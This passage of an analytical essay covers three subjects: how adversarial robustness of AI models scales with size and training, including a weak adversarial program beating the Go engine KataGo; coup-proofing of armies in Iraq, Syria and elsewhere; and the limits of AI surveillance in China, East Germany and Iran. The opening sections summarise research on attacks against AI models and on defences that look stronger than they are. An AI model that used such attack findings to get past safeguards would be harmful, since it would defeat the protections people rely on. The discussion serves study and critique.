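Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed their data and found that the computing power needed to push attack success below 10 per cent grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training. The computing power for its ordinary training would grow faster, so the defence would take a smaller share of the total. Canale does not claim that this holds for the most advanced models.

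Larger models were also more robust in other fields, with qualifications. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in an image model's size cut the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, so each further 13-point cut requires another tenfold increase. The average also included random changes and common kinds of image damage, which are easier to withstand than an attack designed for the model. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that document-retrieval models' resistance to attack improved predictably with size and data only after adversarial training.

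Using more computing power on each answer can also improve robustness, as it did when KataGo searched further. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that the improvement can be large if training has prepared the model to use the extra computation. It also warns that adversarial training can still reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

### Which kind of tradeoff is it?

The theorems of Tsipras and colleagues and of Tramèr and Boneh establish tradeoffs as strict as Bode's, but only for problems in which the useful clues conflict. Nobody has shown that ordinary photographs pose such problems, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the standard image collections do not. In Go, the tradeoff isn't inevitable, because perfect play is possible in principle.

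For known attacks, the evidence fits a fixed-budget tradeoff much better, since joint training, more data and larger models have all reduced the losses. The tradeoff may be avoidable in principle, but the budget required, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 10³⁰ operations, may be impossible to meet with present methods. Someone who has to deploy a model now may therefore still face the tradeoff.

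Attacks missing from training are a different problem, because a defender can't train a model on an attack that nobody has discovered. Larger models and Dai and colleagues' penalty both reduce the problem, but no experiment so far has solved it. KataGo is a strong reason to doubt that greater ability alone will solve it, since the program was already far better than any human when a weak opponent beat it.

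The gap also makes it easy to overestimate a defence. The defended KataGo would have had a perfect score in a test against the original opponent, but a retrained version of that opponent soon won 92 per cent of their games. A government could likewise overestimate a classifier it uses on its citizens, because they can change their behaviour once they learn what it detects.

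## Armies built to prevent coups

Unlike KataGo, an army can turn on the ruler who strengthens it. A coup is a quick seizure of the state by a small group inside it, usually army officers. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that they cannot seize power, and it often leaves the country with an army that fights badly.

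### Trusted families and rival forces

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Officers in Arab states attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Yet Hafez al-Assad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, both still ruled in 1999 despite military defeats.

All three governments gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people with ties of family, tribe or religion to the ruler. In Iraq these were largely men from around Saddam's home town of Tikrit. In Syria they were mostly Alawites, the religious minority to which the Assads belong. Such groups are small. Alawites made up about 12 per cent of Syrians, so if every Alawite man aged 20 to 49 had joined the security forces, they would have provided about 18 members for every 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by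 force during an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000, as in Northern Ireland. A ruler who also needs a large army has to fill it with people from outside the trusted group.

To guard against that army, each ruler built a second one. A parallel force has to be loyal, close to the capital and well enough armed to stop any unit that marches on the palace, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It answers to the ruler through its own chain of command, not through the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and its National Guard between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes long allied to the royal family.

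In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, several security agencies watched the officers and one another. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level of the army. Saddam also moved officers often so they couldn't build a following among their troops, and he discouraged units from talking to each other or training together. The Saudi air force restricted fuel on training flights, which limited how far a rebellious pilot could fly.

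More surprisingly, all three governments also paid for military academies and staff colleges. Quinlivan argues that well-trained officers see how much force a coup would need, so they want detailed plans and more units, which means more people can give the plot away. If each conspirator has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret about 60 per cent of the time with 10 people and about 13 per cent of the time with 40.

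These arrangements can weaken a country in war even if each unit is good. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two divisions that it was holding back, so the troops who made the first assault, when they had the advantage of surprise, had none. Syria sent the T-62s into battle later, in desperate attempts to break through.

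A force built to protect a ruler can also threaten him. In June 1973 Iraq's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government, and Iraq afterwards divided responsibility for protecting the regime among several agencies. When Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, four brigades meant to defend the regime. Rifaat sent them into the city in March 1984 and backed down only after a confrontation with two other parallel forces. Assad kept power partly because he had not relied on a single force to protect him.

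### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A more dangerous enemy requires a stronger army, which seems to make a coup more likely.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that this overlooks how a serious enemy can keep an army loyal, because officers who seize power inherit that enemy. Soldiers in Mali overthrew their president in March 2012, during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, and then had to face the rebellion themselves.

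In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength s, which is the general's competence multiplied by the army's resources. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), where 1 is the strength of the ruler's own guards. The army defeats an outside threat of size T with probability s/(s + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, keeping the present job is worth b, and defeat by anyone is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs c. The general stays loyal if

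b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

The left side is the value of loyalty and the right side is the value of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. If the army has strength 4 and the threat has size 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so the general rebels. If the threat grows to size 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal. The larger threat lowers the value of both options, but it lowers the value of a coup more because a rebel general has more to lose to the enemy.

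The table compares this army with one half as strong.

| Strength of the army | Small threat (size 1) | Large threat (size 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | General stays loyal; army wins 67% of the time | General stays loyal; army wins 33% of the time |
| 4 | General attempts a coup, which succeeds 80% of the time | General stays loyal; army wins 50% of the time |

In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always choose an army that will stay loyal, although it may be weaker than the country needs. Coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who prepares for a large threat faces a rebellion if it turns out to be small, but preparing for a small threat leaves a loyal army that will probably lose to a large one.

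The model also implies that rulers should appoint the most competent generals they can find, because competence has no downside for rulers, and should keep them loyal by giving them privileges and limiting their resources. This contradicts the common view that dictators prefer loyal officers to able ones.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have less reason to save the ruler from an uprising or a rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves out this possibility because its general gets nothing if the enemy wins.

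The dilemma is milder for some rulers. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that leaders who win power through a long rebellion have already had to trust their commanders with real authority, so each side has good reason to believe the other's promises to share power afterwards.

### Iraq's army against Iran

Saddam had good reason to fear his officers. The Iraqi army had carried out several successful coups, and his own party had come to power with the help of one. According to one of his generals, he compared the army to a pet tiger.

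Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* that authoritarian regimes organize their armies around the threats they fear most, and that practices can differ between units of the same army. Iraq's practices changed a great deal during its war with Iran, which began when Iraq invaded in September 1980. The table shows the changes in the Republican Guard, the main parallel force.

| Practice | Most of the army early in the war | Republican Guard from 1986–87 |
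|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Party loyalty and ties to Tikrit often outweighed skill | Performance in battle counted for more, and Saddam removed incompetent relatives |
| Training | Little practice in large operations | Day-and-night training, with attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| Command | Baghdad made most decisions, and officers changed posts often | Commanders had more control over battles and stayed with their units |
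| Information | Agents spied on officers, who were afraid to talk to one another | Officers planned together and shared information between services |

Iraqi troops reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days of invading but could not clear it of defenders. They won control only on 24 October, after Saddam committed the Guard's single brigade and a special forces brigade, which had just finished a hurried course in city fighting. Even then, part of the Guard went back to Baghdad to protect the regime. Iran had recovered most of its lost territory by mid-1982. Iraq's Popular Army, a large party militia with about two months' training, often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

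The rules that prevented plotting also kept Saddam from learning how the war was going. Commanders who feared execution hid their losses and so received no reinforcements. Senior officers later said that they often heard news of the front from the media before they heard it from their own subordinates.

After Iran captured Iraq's Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam's generals persuaded him that static defence could lose the war. He expanded the Republican Guard from about seven brigades to 28 and took its units out of the front line to retrain. In the first half of 1988, Iraq won back virtually all the territory it had lost over the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that August.

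Iraq had also used chemical weapons since 1983 and imported nearly four times as many arms as Iran by value, but these advantages had not ended the stalemate earlier. The Guard also improved much more than the rest of the army, which faced the same enemy. This is good evidence that Saddam's restrictions had been holding the army back. It is harder to say which restriction mattered most, because he changed them all at about the same time and also gave the Guard many of his best soldiers.

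Talmadge (2013) argues in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that Saddam made the reforms, giving his officers more freedom, once Iran seemed more dangerous to him than the officers did.

### Defeat in 1991 and 2003

Talmadge finds that the army became ineffective again after the war, as the threats Saddam perceived changed. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that he went back to preferring loyalty over competence. They traced the 27 people who had served in Saddam's high command in 1987 and 1988. Over the next two years or so, nineteen kept their posts or were promoted, two retired, and two died. The fate of the other four is unknown.

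This is evidence against a widespread purge, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Saddam did remove much of the Guard's wartime leadership, and a general who keeps his post may still lose the freedom to train and command. The army's chief of staff later said in an interview that the Guard had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 without his knowledge.

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991 in a ground war of about 100 hours. That defeat is a poor test of coup-proofing because the coalition was so much stronger that a well-run Iraqi army would probably have lost too.

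The revolt that followed is a better example. The regime had lost the war badly but kept enough loyal troops to survive. Soldiers returning from Kuwait rose against it around Basra, and the uprising spread north at about 100 kilometres a day. The Kurds rebelled as well. Baghdad stayed quiet, and police there remained at their posts. Saddam had kept at least two Guard brigades in the area throughout the war. Quinlivan also credits the regime's control of food and the many residents who owed their jobs to it.

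Saddam added another force, the Special Republican Guard, to protect him from the ordinary Republican Guard as well as everyone else. Accounts differ on whether he created it before or after the war over Kuwait.

In March 2003 the United States invaded to remove Saddam, so holding back troops to stay in power after a defeat no longer made sense. He still kept the ordinary Republican Guard out of Baghdad. He also left important bridges standing, partly because he expected to need them to send troops against an uprising in the south. Baghdad fell in three weeks. A better-organized army would probably have lost too, but perhaps more slowly and with greater losses for the invaders.

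### What happens in other countries

Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing reduced the risk of coups. In an earlier study, which McMahon and Slantchev discuss, Powell found that coup-proofing made coups less frequent and less likely to succeed. Erica De Bruin studied rival security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that attempted coups are more likely to fail where such forces exist, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt because regular officers resent it.

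Rarer coups don't necessarily make a ruler safe in the long run. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that the number of coups fell but that rulers still faced a high risk over their longer time in office. A ruler with a 5 per cent risk each year for 10 years and one with a 2 per cent risk for 25 years both have about a 40 per cent chance of losing power in a coup. Measures that deter senior officers may not deter lower-ranking combat officers, and vice versa, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities (Albrecht and Eibl, 2018).

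Excluding rivals from the army can turn the risk of a coup into a risk of civil war. Philip Roessler found this in a 2011 study of sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers often used ethnicity as a rough guide to loyalty. People shut out of the army and government lose the chance to seize power from inside, but they have more reason to rebel. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a ruler may accept this trade-off because a visible rebellion gives the remaining officers a reason to stay loyal. Powell expects the danger of civil war to depend on how much the ruler fears a coup. A government that is afraid to send its best troops away from the capital will find it hard to stop a rebellion in the provinces.

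Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt compared armies in wars between states from the 1960s to 1999. They found that an army did worse in battle when its government had divided the armed forces more than its opponent had. Their finding agrees with the Iraqi evidence, but comparisons between countries have a common weakness.

Rulers who coup-proof are usually in danger already. Suppose insecure rulers face a 10 per cent risk of a coup each year, which coup-proofing cuts to 6 per cent, while secure rulers face a 2 per cent risk and don't coup-proof. A simple comparison would show that coups were three times as common where rulers coup-proofed, even though the measures had prevented four in ten of the coups those rulers would otherwise have faced. In evidence about wars, selection can instead exaggerate the effect of coup-proofing. Insecure governments often run poor, divided countries whose armies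 would fight badly anyway, so researchers may blame coup-proofing for weaknesses it did not cause. They can adjust for wealth and past coups, but not fully for what a ruler knows about his own officers.

Comparing units of one army avoids some of this problem. South Vietnam, another of Talmadge's cases, allows such a comparison in its final weeks. On 10 March 1975, with North Vietnamese divisions attacking in the north of the country, President Nguyen Van Thieu ordered the Airborne troops there back to Saigon because he feared a coup. The defence of the region collapsed before the end of the month. In April, the 18th Division, whose commander Thieu had largely left alone, held the town of Xuan Loc for 11 days against a much larger force. But that commander was also unusually able, and it isn't clear whether he owed his post to merit or luck, so the comparison is suggestive at best. South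 Vietnam had also lost much of its American support, which no change in command could have replaced.

### Syria's survival and collapse

Syria was one of the most coup-prone countries in the world before Hafez al-Assad took power. Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups there between 1949 and 1970. Syria had none in the next 54 years, and power passed from Hafez to his son Bashar in 2000.

Mass protests began in March 2011 and grew into a civil war. The army lost perhaps half its strength to desertion, defection and casualties. Many of those who left were Sunni conscripts, from Syria's religious majority. But the Alawite-led units around Damascus held together, and no group of generals removed Assad. In Egypt, the army had pushed out President Hosni Mubarak that February after 18 days of protests. The two countries differed in many ways, but coup-proofing probably helped Assad survive the period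 when his officers could most easily have ended his rule.

It did not give Assad enough soldiers to win. The Alawites already seemed too few, by Quinlivan's arithmetic, to hold down the whole country alone. In July 2015 Assad publicly admitted that the army was short of men and had given up some areas to hold others. Fighters from Iran's allies, above all the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, were already supporting him, and Russia began bombing his opponents that September. With this help he had retaken most of the country by 2020.

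Assad's regime fell in less than two weeks. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north-west. They held most of Aleppo, Syria's second city, within three days and took Hama on 5 December. On 8 December other rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Moscow. Many of his soldiers had taken off their uniforms and gone home.

Coup-proofing alone can't explain this collapse, because the regime had been coup-proofed throughout the years it survived. Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership that autumn, and Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine. Iran began to withdraw its commanders two days before Damascus fell. The rebels had also spent years building a better-organized force.

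The regime had also run out of money. Syria's economy had shrunk by more than half since 2010, and its currency had fallen from roughly 50 to the dollar to around 15,000. An ordinary soldier's monthly pay was worth a few tens of dollars at most. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but it came too late to matter and would have bought them very little.

The loss of foreign support and the army's poverty therefore explain the timing better than the way Assad had organized his forces. Coup-proofing still played a part, because it had left him with a small trusted core and a large army with little reason to fight for him. He therefore needed foreign fighters and aircraft. A more unified army might have held out longer in 2024, but it might also have removed Assad in 2011. He fell because most of the army stopped fighting, which is closer to the betrayal Paine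 describes than to a coup.

### Threats that the rulers knew about

Each of these rulers fell to an enemy he knew about, after weakening his defences against it to protect himself from coups. Thieu knew that North Vietnam might invade, and Assad had been fighting rebels for more than 13 years. Saddam knew in 2003 that an American army was on his border, although he seems to have misjudged how far it would go.

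Building an army to prevent coups can be a reasonable choice for the ruler, if not for the country. Saddam lost most of his army's gains in Iran in 1982 and stayed in power for another 21 years, whereas a successful coup could have killed him within hours. He could also reverse the choice, as he did in 1986, when the balance of dangers changed. A ruler who keeps the best tanks in the capital may care more about staying in power than about winning wars. He may have judged every threat correctly, unlike a forester who misjudges where sparks will land.

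Preventing coups conflicts with winning wars partly because a ruler's budget is fixed. More loyal soldiers would ease that tradeoff, and a ruler who could replace soldiers with machines might escape much of it. But some of the conflict would remain however much the ruler spent on troops, because officers who can plan together, move several units at once and act without waiting for orders are better at both winning battles and carrying out coups. No theorem proves that the conflict is unavoidable, and many democracies have armies that fight well and don't seize power. A ruler whom the officers don't accept as legitimate has fewer ways to avoid it.

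Coup-proofing did create one real weakness by distorting the information that reached Saddam. His agents watched his own officers more closely than they watched Iran, and the officers learned to hide bad news from him. The war with Iran was in its sixth year before his generals could persuade him to change how the army fought.

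## Surveillance in China, East Germany and Iran

Saddam needed thousands of agents just to watch his army. Watching a whole population for signs of revolt takes far more, and some governments now give part of this work to AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that these governments face a problem that better AI can't solve. Any system that predicts who is a threat will make mistakes, and the government can only choose which kind of mistake it prefers.

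### Punishing the innocent or missing opponents

A system of this kind scores each person on how dangerous they seem, and the police act on everyone above some threshold. If the police lower the threshold, they catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who may turn against the regime.

The choice is harder because opponents are rare. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 opponents, and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of them and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 opponents, but also 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged are opponents.

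Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly conclude from arithmetic like this that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but a ruler may only need one that is good enough. If the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the list contains about 100 innocent people and 99 opponents.

The table shows two ways to reach that lower rate of false alarms, assuming that opponents' scores and everyone else's follow bell curves of the same width.

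| System | Opponents caught, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, low threshold | Nearly 100 | 50,000 |
| Original system, middle threshold | 99 | 10,000 |
| Original system, high threshold | 82 | 100 |
| Better system | 99 | 100 |

Raising the threshold of the original system lets 18 opponents escape. The better system avoids this because its average scores for the two groups are 30 per cent further apart. Any given system therefore still involves the dilemma, but better information eases it, much as a larger budget eases a fixed-budget tradeoff.

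A second check can do the same job. If it is also 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it clears all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and still flags 98 of the opponents. If both checks use the same data, they will probably share many mistakes.

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checks create a bottleneck. If an officer needs an hour for each alert, 10,000 alerts are about a year's work for six officers. A police state can easily do that for one scan of a city, but not if the system flags another 10,000 people every day. The police can also set a low threshold for watching someone more closely and a high one for an arrest. A false alarm then does less damage, because most innocent people on the list never learn they were on it.

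In a mass revolt, opponents are no longer rare. If 100,000 of the million people oppose the regime, a system that is 99 per cent accurate flags 99,000 of them and only 9,000 others. More than 90 per cent of the people on the list are now opponents, but there are far too many for the police to arrest.

### What people hide and what officials report

Anastasopoulos and Lian's stronger argument is that people adapt. Once people learn which signals the police look for, they use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person. If half of the 100 opponents made themselves look like everyone else, the system would catch at most about 50. The police can retrain it, but only on methods people have already used, just as researchers train AI models to resist attacks they already know about.

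Repression can also spoil the data that an AI system learns from. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that frightened people reveal less, which leaves less useful information for training. An earlier summary of this work, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a test on censorship in China. The AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell most in times of crisis, when people say what they really think. Collecting more data did not easily fix this. The result matters most for systems that try to judge opinions, and less for cameras that match faces to identity cards, since those don't depend on people being frank.

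Officials distort the data as well. The Chinese government judges local officials partly by how well they keep order, so they have reason to hide unrest, or to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have reason to overstate how accurate the systems are. Leaders then see numbers that look precise but rest on bad information, as Saddam did when his officers hid their losses. AI could reduce this problem if cameras and phones sent data straight to the capital, but not where local officials still decide what to record.

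### Does police AI reduce protest?

The best evidence that surveillance AI works comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines police contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. It compares prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because police buy AI where there is already unrest, a simple comparison of prefectures would make it look useless or harmful.

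Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people protest there too. They worked out which weather favoured unrest and tested whether it had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half when combined with camera purchases. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect rich or well-run local government.

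The figure of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about a half. In average weather, more police AI made hardly any difference to unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they don't consider AI the main source of China's political stability so far. Their study is still good evidence that the technology can dampen local unrest, which is what police bought it for. But it can't show what happens when people across the country protest over the same grievance.

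Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a government has to keep moderate critics content, for instance by spending on welfare, when it can't tell them from its most determined opponents. With better information, it can identify the determined opponents and arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that links population databases, identity-card scanners and internet monitoring. For example, when someone on a police blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the government, the system alerts the local police, who can stop them. Xu compared how county spending changed in the roughly 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 and in the 280 or so that finished later.

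Counties with the finished system later spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on public security, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in public benefits was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so the counties weren't just moving money to security.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties had only about one more known political prisoner a year per ten counties than the others did, though this nearly doubled the usual number. The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which.

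Xu did not measure protest, and more arrests don't necessarily mean less of it. But the findings suggest how surveillance could create a weakness. Moderates who receive less from the government have more to complain about, and arresting a few determined opponents won't help the government much if some event leads the moderates to protest. Nobody has shown that this has happened in China.

Surveillance may also affect how people feel about the government. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, found that digital surveillance and human informers both discouraged people from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance did less harm to trust and to the regime's legitimacy. This advantage may depend on people not thinking much about digital surveillance. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which used a survey experiment and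 50 interviews in China, found that telling people more about digital control greatly reduced their support for it, especially if they felt it targeted them personally.

China's police also rely on much more than AI. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the Communist Party's control owes less to facial recognition than to a huge organization of human watchers. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* found that the government had not built an all-seeing system, despite its plan to cover every important public space with cameras. If the Party's control depends mostly on human watchers, then neither China's stability nor its failures show much about AI.

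### Health codes and blank paper

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China assigned people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones, which determined whether they could travel or enter public places. People with a red code could be confined to their homes, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

In 2022 officials in the province of Henan also used the codes against bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' accounts after a corruption scandal, and some depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. The city later admitted that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 people red, and it punished five officials. Depositors still protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and the authorities began repaying some of them that month.

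The defence itself failed in Henan, because a tool for keeping order gave people a new grievance. The officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, so the failure did not come from a mistaken prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such episodes also weaken what they call the panopticon bluff. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon was a design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching them at any moment. People may likewise obey a government that they believe sees everything, and become bolder when they find that it doesn't. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the Henan affair changed people's willingness to protest.

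In October 2022, a protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners that condemned lockdowns and called for the removal of the country's "dictator". In late November, after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city under lockdown, crowds gathered in several cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) says the movement had grown over months despite heavy surveillance and censorship.

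On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. Police also detained or pressured some protesters, and censors suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government controls people too tightly and then abruptly loosens control.

The policy of eliminating Covid was certainly fragile by the end. It had lasted nearly three years and collapsed within two weeks of the protests, although economic damage and the spread of a more infectious variant had already strained it. The Communist Party gave up a policy that had become very costly, but it kept control of the country and then pursued some of the people who had defied it. Being able to retreat that quickly seems to make a ruler less brittle.

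The events of 2022 are also weak evidence about the threshold dilemma. Wrong red codes made people angry, but the lockdowns would have been unpopular even if every code had been correct. The police then had the easier task of finding people who had already appeared in public, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this well.

### Why revolutions surprise almost everyone

The blank pages revealed opinions that many people had kept to themselves. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this concealment "preference falsification", which means publicly supporting something one privately dislikes. It can make a hated government look secure even to the people who hate it.

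Kuran uses it to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised so many people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded that his position was very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would probably survive.

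In Kuran's model, people decide which side to support in public by weighing two things. They gain more from joining a side when it has more supporters, and they pay a psychological cost for hiding their real views. Let x be how much someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to support it openly. If both effects are equally strong and grow in a straight line, supporting the opposition is worth S + x and supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person therefore changes sides when

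S > 1 − x.

Someone with an x of 0.7 changes sides when they expect more than 30 per cent of people to do the same. If the government adds a penalty of 0.4 for open opposition, that person waits until they expect more than 50 per cent to change sides. The penalty hides people's dislike of the government without reducing it. A revolt becomes less likely to start, but the government also gets less warning of how large it could become.

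A tiny change can turn a minor protest into a revolution. Suppose ten workers all hate the regime. The first will march alone. The second and third will each march if two others do, the fourth if three others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first worker marches. If the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one companion, all ten march. Someone who knew what every worker thought, and almost exactly how brave each one was, could still have predicted the wrong outcome.

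### What the Stasi knew

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was unusually well placed to overcome this problem. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* notes that such an organization is expensive, damages trust and economic growth, and may itself threaten the ruler, which is one reason modern dictators prefer digital surveillance.

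In June 1989 the Stasi reported that about 2,500 people were active in some 160 opposition groups, with a hard core of about 60 people. It had managed to find these activists even though they were only about one in every 6,500 East Germans. Its informers also helped to lead two of the new political parties that autumn.

The Stasi also understood many of the reasons for public discontent. As thousands left for the West through Hungary, Stasi reports listed shortages of goods, limits on travel and frustration with officials among their motives. On 31 August Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out, referring to the 1953 uprising that Soviet tanks had crushed. One assured him that it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

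Regular Monday demonstrations in Leipzig began less than four weeks later. According to Lohmann, people demonstrated on 13 Mondays in a row, and more than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. That crowd was over 100 times the number of active opponents the Stasi had counted in the whole country.

Most of these demonstrators had probably not belonged to any opposition group that the Stasi could infiltrate. They joined as they saw others march safely. The turning point came on 9 October, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Police, soldiers and armed militia were standing by, but the authorities did not order them to fire. East Germans then had much better evidence that protesting was safe.

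Hidden opinions only partly explain East Germany's collapse. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* emphasizes that successful movements in Hungary and Poland earlier that year encouraged East Germans. The Soviet Union was also no longer willing to send tanks. The historian Stephen Kotkin puts more weight on the system's internal decay, calling East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run", although a critic in The New York Review of Books objects that this understates the opposition's role.

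These accounts can all be partly right. A bank run, like a revolution, speeds up as people see others taking part, and it is most dangerous to a bank that is already in trouble. Better information would not have paid East Germany's debts or restored Soviet support. The leaders could have reduced the anger by letting people travel, but when they opened the border, the state soon lost its reason to exist. It became part of a united Germany in October 1990.

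East Germany is therefore a poor example of a government that fell because it was badly informed. The Stasi knew who its active opponents were and why many other people were unhappy, but it couldn't work out how many of them would march once it seemed safe. That would probably be hard to predict with AI too, because people often don't know whether they would march themselves.

### Cameras and killings in Iran

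Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Iranian woman, died in September 2022 after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and the government responded partly by installing AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the code in public.

The problem with these cameras was the opposite of the rare-events problem. So many women were breaking the rule openly that even perfect identification could have left the government with far more offenders than it could punish.

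A larger uprising began on 28 December 2025, when people in Tehran's bazaar protested over the economy. By the time the government cut off the internet, the protests had reached all 31 provinces and about 190 cities, according to Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026). The shutdown made it harder for protesters to organize and for outsiders to learn what was happening. It presumably also deprived the government of much of what it could learn by monitoring people online.

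Security forces crushed the uprising by killing thousands of people, with the worst violence on 8 and 9 January. The death toll remains uncertain. On 21 January the government put it at 3,117 (De Ruiter, 2026, *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*). By then Iran Human Rights, a Norway-based group, had verified the deaths of at least 3,428 protesters in only 15 of the country's provinces.

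HRANA, a US-based rights group, had counted at least 4,900 dead by that day and was examining another 9,387 reported deaths, according to The National (2026). The European Conservative's *Human Rights Group* gives HRANA's later figures as 5,520 protesters confirmed dead, 17,091 possible deaths under investigation and at least 41,283 arrests. The highest figure comes from Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster, which says documents it reviewed show more than 36,500 killed in the two worst days.

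A United Nations fact-finding mission called the crackdown the deadliest since the 1979 revolution and said the true death toll was probably "much higher" than the official one, according to Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures*. The mission concluded in September 2026 that the government had committed crimes against humanity, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. HRANA's confirmed count is a reasonable minimum, but the evidence doesn't yet support a precise total.

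Iran's cameras did not prevent the uprising, but the government had bought them to enforce a dress code, not to detect anger about the economy. There is also little sign that they made the regime easier to overthrow. The Islamic Republic was still in power that September, despite a war with the United States that began on 28 February with a new wave of American and Israeli airstrikes.

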